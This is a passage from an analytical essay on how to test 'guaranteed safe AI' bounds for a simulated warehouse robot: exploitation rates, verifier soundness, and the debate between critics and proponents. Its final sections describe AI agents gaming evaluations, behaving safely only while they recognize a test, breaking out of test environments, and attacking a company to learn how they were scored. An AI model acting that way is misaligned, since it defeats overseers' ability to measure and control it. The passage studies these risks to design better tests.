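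Suppose the model's errors would make 1% of certified plans unsafe, and the monitor and a backup controller prevent 90% of those accidents. The accident rate would then be 0.1%, but only if someone has established the 90% figure for plans chosen by a strong planner. Errors are easier to detect with a monitor than with the scores that Tian and colleagues tested on plans before execution, because a monitor can compare predictions with what actually happens. Its warning may still come too late for the warehouse robot, whose first unexpected observation could be the collision. A tester could run the experiment with and without the monitor and count how often a warning comes early enough to stop the robot.

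### Whom each result would favour

Suppose 12 of 3,000 certified plans are unsafe at a budget of 100, and 90 of 3,000 are unsafe at a budget of 1,000,000. The claimed bound of 1% allows about 30 unsafe plans on average, so the guarantee is false for this system. A rise from 0.1% to 0.8% would be compatible with the bound and favour neither side.

How strongly a broken bound supports the critics depends on why it broke. If the unsafe plans also violate the specification on the cautious map, the verifier has a bug, which is little evidence about whether adequate world models are possible. If the cautious map shows the plans as safe, its builders omitted something important, even in a simulated building much simpler than a real one. That would be strong evidence against their way of building models and moderate evidence against guaranteed safe AI for physical systems.

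The proponents' best reply is that this system never qualified, because the definition requires the model to include every relevant effect. They would be right about the definition, but if they can say this after every failure, no result can count against their claim. They should therefore have to approve the map before the test. They could then repair it and repeat the experiment in new warehouses. If every repaired map failed in some new way, the critics' case would become much stronger.

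The results would favour the proponents if the rate stayed flat and within the bound under stronger search and on wider tests, provided that the rate climbed with the weakened verifier and the verifier under test accepted a useful share of plans. This would be strong evidence for the kinds of warehouse tested but weak evidence for physical systems in general. Critics could reply that a simulator is a closed and well-understood domain. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use such domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but point to current and near-future AI in general to show why guarantees matter.

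That reply is fair as long as the ground truth is a simulator whose rules somebody wrote. Proponents would have to repeat part of the experiment in real buildings to answer it. A flat curve is also a test result, so by their own argument about testing, it can support the assumptions behind a proof but can't replace the proof for plans nobody has tried.

The verifier might instead certify a plan on only 25 of the 5,000 tasks, with no failures. The failure rate would look flat at zero, but with so few plans its 95% upper limit would be 11%. This would moderately favour the critics. In his comment, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses as "risible" the claim that sound models can be conservative without becoming vacuous, and he would expect a verifier that rejects nearly everything. The result would count against the system's usefulness but not against the soundness of its bound.

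Proponents could reply that a low acceptance rate is sometimes good enough. Hatfield-Dodds criticized a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to make DNA synthesis machines verify that their products are safe for humans. He thought this would require vast progress in microbiology. Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, answered in a comment on Ammann's post that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list approved by a safety board. Such a machine would reject almost every possible sequence but could still be useful. The reply is less convincing for a warehouse robot, which has to complete most of its tasks.

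Proponents could also argue that better models will permit more plans. The tester can check this by surveying half of the unsurveyed areas, updating the cautious map and running the experiment again. If the verifier accepts many more plans and the exploitation rate stays within the bound, the argument holds. If every increase in acceptance pushes the rate above the bound, critics will have good evidence that every model is either too loose or too tight to be usable, at least for this method and this kind of building.

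### Extrapolating to planners that can manipulate the test

Results at even the largest budget in the experiment are weak evidence about much larger budgets, at which the same planner may find rarer exploits. A more capable planner may also behave differently. Gao and colleagues warn about one such change, adversarial Goodhart, in which the system being optimized actively manipulates the proxy. They did not expect their experiments to capture it, because their models weren't capable enough. They advise caution in extrapolating their scaling laws, which may break down once systems can manipulate the proxy, and suggest that the change might be abrupt and interrupt earlier trends.

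Best-of-n and CEM only generate and rank plans. They may choose a plan that disables a sensor if the model scores it well, but they can't read the verifier's code or work out how the tester will judge them. An AI agent used as a planner might do both. It might also recognize the test and behave safely until it is over, a possibility that Dalrymple and colleagues raise as a limit on all empirical evaluation. Its exploitation curve could then stay at zero at every budget in the test, whatever it did in a real warehouse. Testers can no longer set this possibility aside. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that AI agents attacked a real company during an evaluation in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

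A tester should therefore measure AI agents separately rather than predict their behaviour from curves fitted to best-of-n or CEM. The agent should have no access to the ground truth, the scoring program or the logs, and the tester should check the logs against a record that the agent cannot reach. Some runs should also look as much like ordinary operation as possible, so the tester can see whether the agent behaves differently when a test is harder to recognize.

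A sound bound could still hold for such an agent, since it covers every certified plan no matter how the agent found it. Omohundro's version of the gatekeeper relies on this. The AI system may run any computation, but it must supply a proof with each plan, and a simple program checks the proof before the plan takes effect. The bound limits the harm only if the agent has no other way to affect the world and cannot alter the checker. An agent that breaks out of its test environment violates the first condition, and a rate measured only on certified plans would not include the damage.
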